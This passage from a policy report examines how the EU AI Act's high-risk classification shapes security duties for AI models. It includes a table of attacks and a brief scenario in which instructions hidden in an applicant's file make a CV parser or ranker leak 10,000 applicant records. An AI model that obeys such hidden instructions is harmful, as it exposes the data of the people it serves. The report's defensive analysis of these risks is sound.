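| Extraction of training data | Manage privacy risks | GDPR, and Article 15 for high-risk systems | Keeping customer records out of training |
| Malicious package | Check suppliers | Supplier checks in New York, EU duties on manufacturers | Pinned versions and delayed routine updates |
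| Backdoor in a rented model | Check the provider | Article 15, for high-risk systems | No reliable way to find it, but permissions limit the damage |
| Copying through queries | Control outside access to the model | No specific duty on the deployer | None if the model is rented |

### Assistants outside the high-risk category

Like the EU retailer's assistant, many widely used assistants are outside the high-risk category. In its overview of the AI Act, the European Commission says that most AI systems pose limited to no risk, but that assessment does not measure how many records an attacker could steal through them.

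*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) points out that large language models are not inherently high-risk. It lists 23 duties in the Act that concern safety, cybersecurity, robustness or closely related matters. Fifteen fall on providers of high-risk systems. Only two mention deployers, and both concern serious incidents. The list omits some duties that could affect security, such as following the provider's instructions, but it shows that much of the Act's protection depends on the high-risk label.

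The boundary can also separate systems that face the same attack. The Commission's draft classification guidelines treat a tool that ranks applicants as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). A CV parser, which extracts details such as past jobs, can be exempt from most of the duties because its task is narrow, though its provider must register it. Both systems read files from strangers, so if both could open the full applicant database, instructions hidden in a file could make either one leak the same 10,000 records.

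Having an employee approve each ranking would not take the ranker out of the high-risk category, because the draft guidelines base classification on the system's intended purpose. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, so some of these boundaries could still change.

The mandate's narrow scope greatly reduces its average effect. Suppose one assistant in ten is high-risk, another invented figure, and the rule raises the use of restricted permissions from 50% to 90% among those assistants only. The average across all assistants rises to just 54%. The saving is still $54,000 for each assistant the rule covers, but averages about $5,400 across all assistants.

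General law can still prevent some attacks on the assistants left out. IBM found that breaches of AI systems often began with familiar problems, including vulnerable applications, compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud accounts. A data-protection authority can require a company to fix these without classifying its AI. But before the leak, no rule explicitly required either the EU retailer or the US retailer to restrict its assistant to one customer's orders. Their obligations differ mostly after the leak, when the EU retailer has 72 hours to report it and may have to explain to an authority why its assistant could read the whole database.
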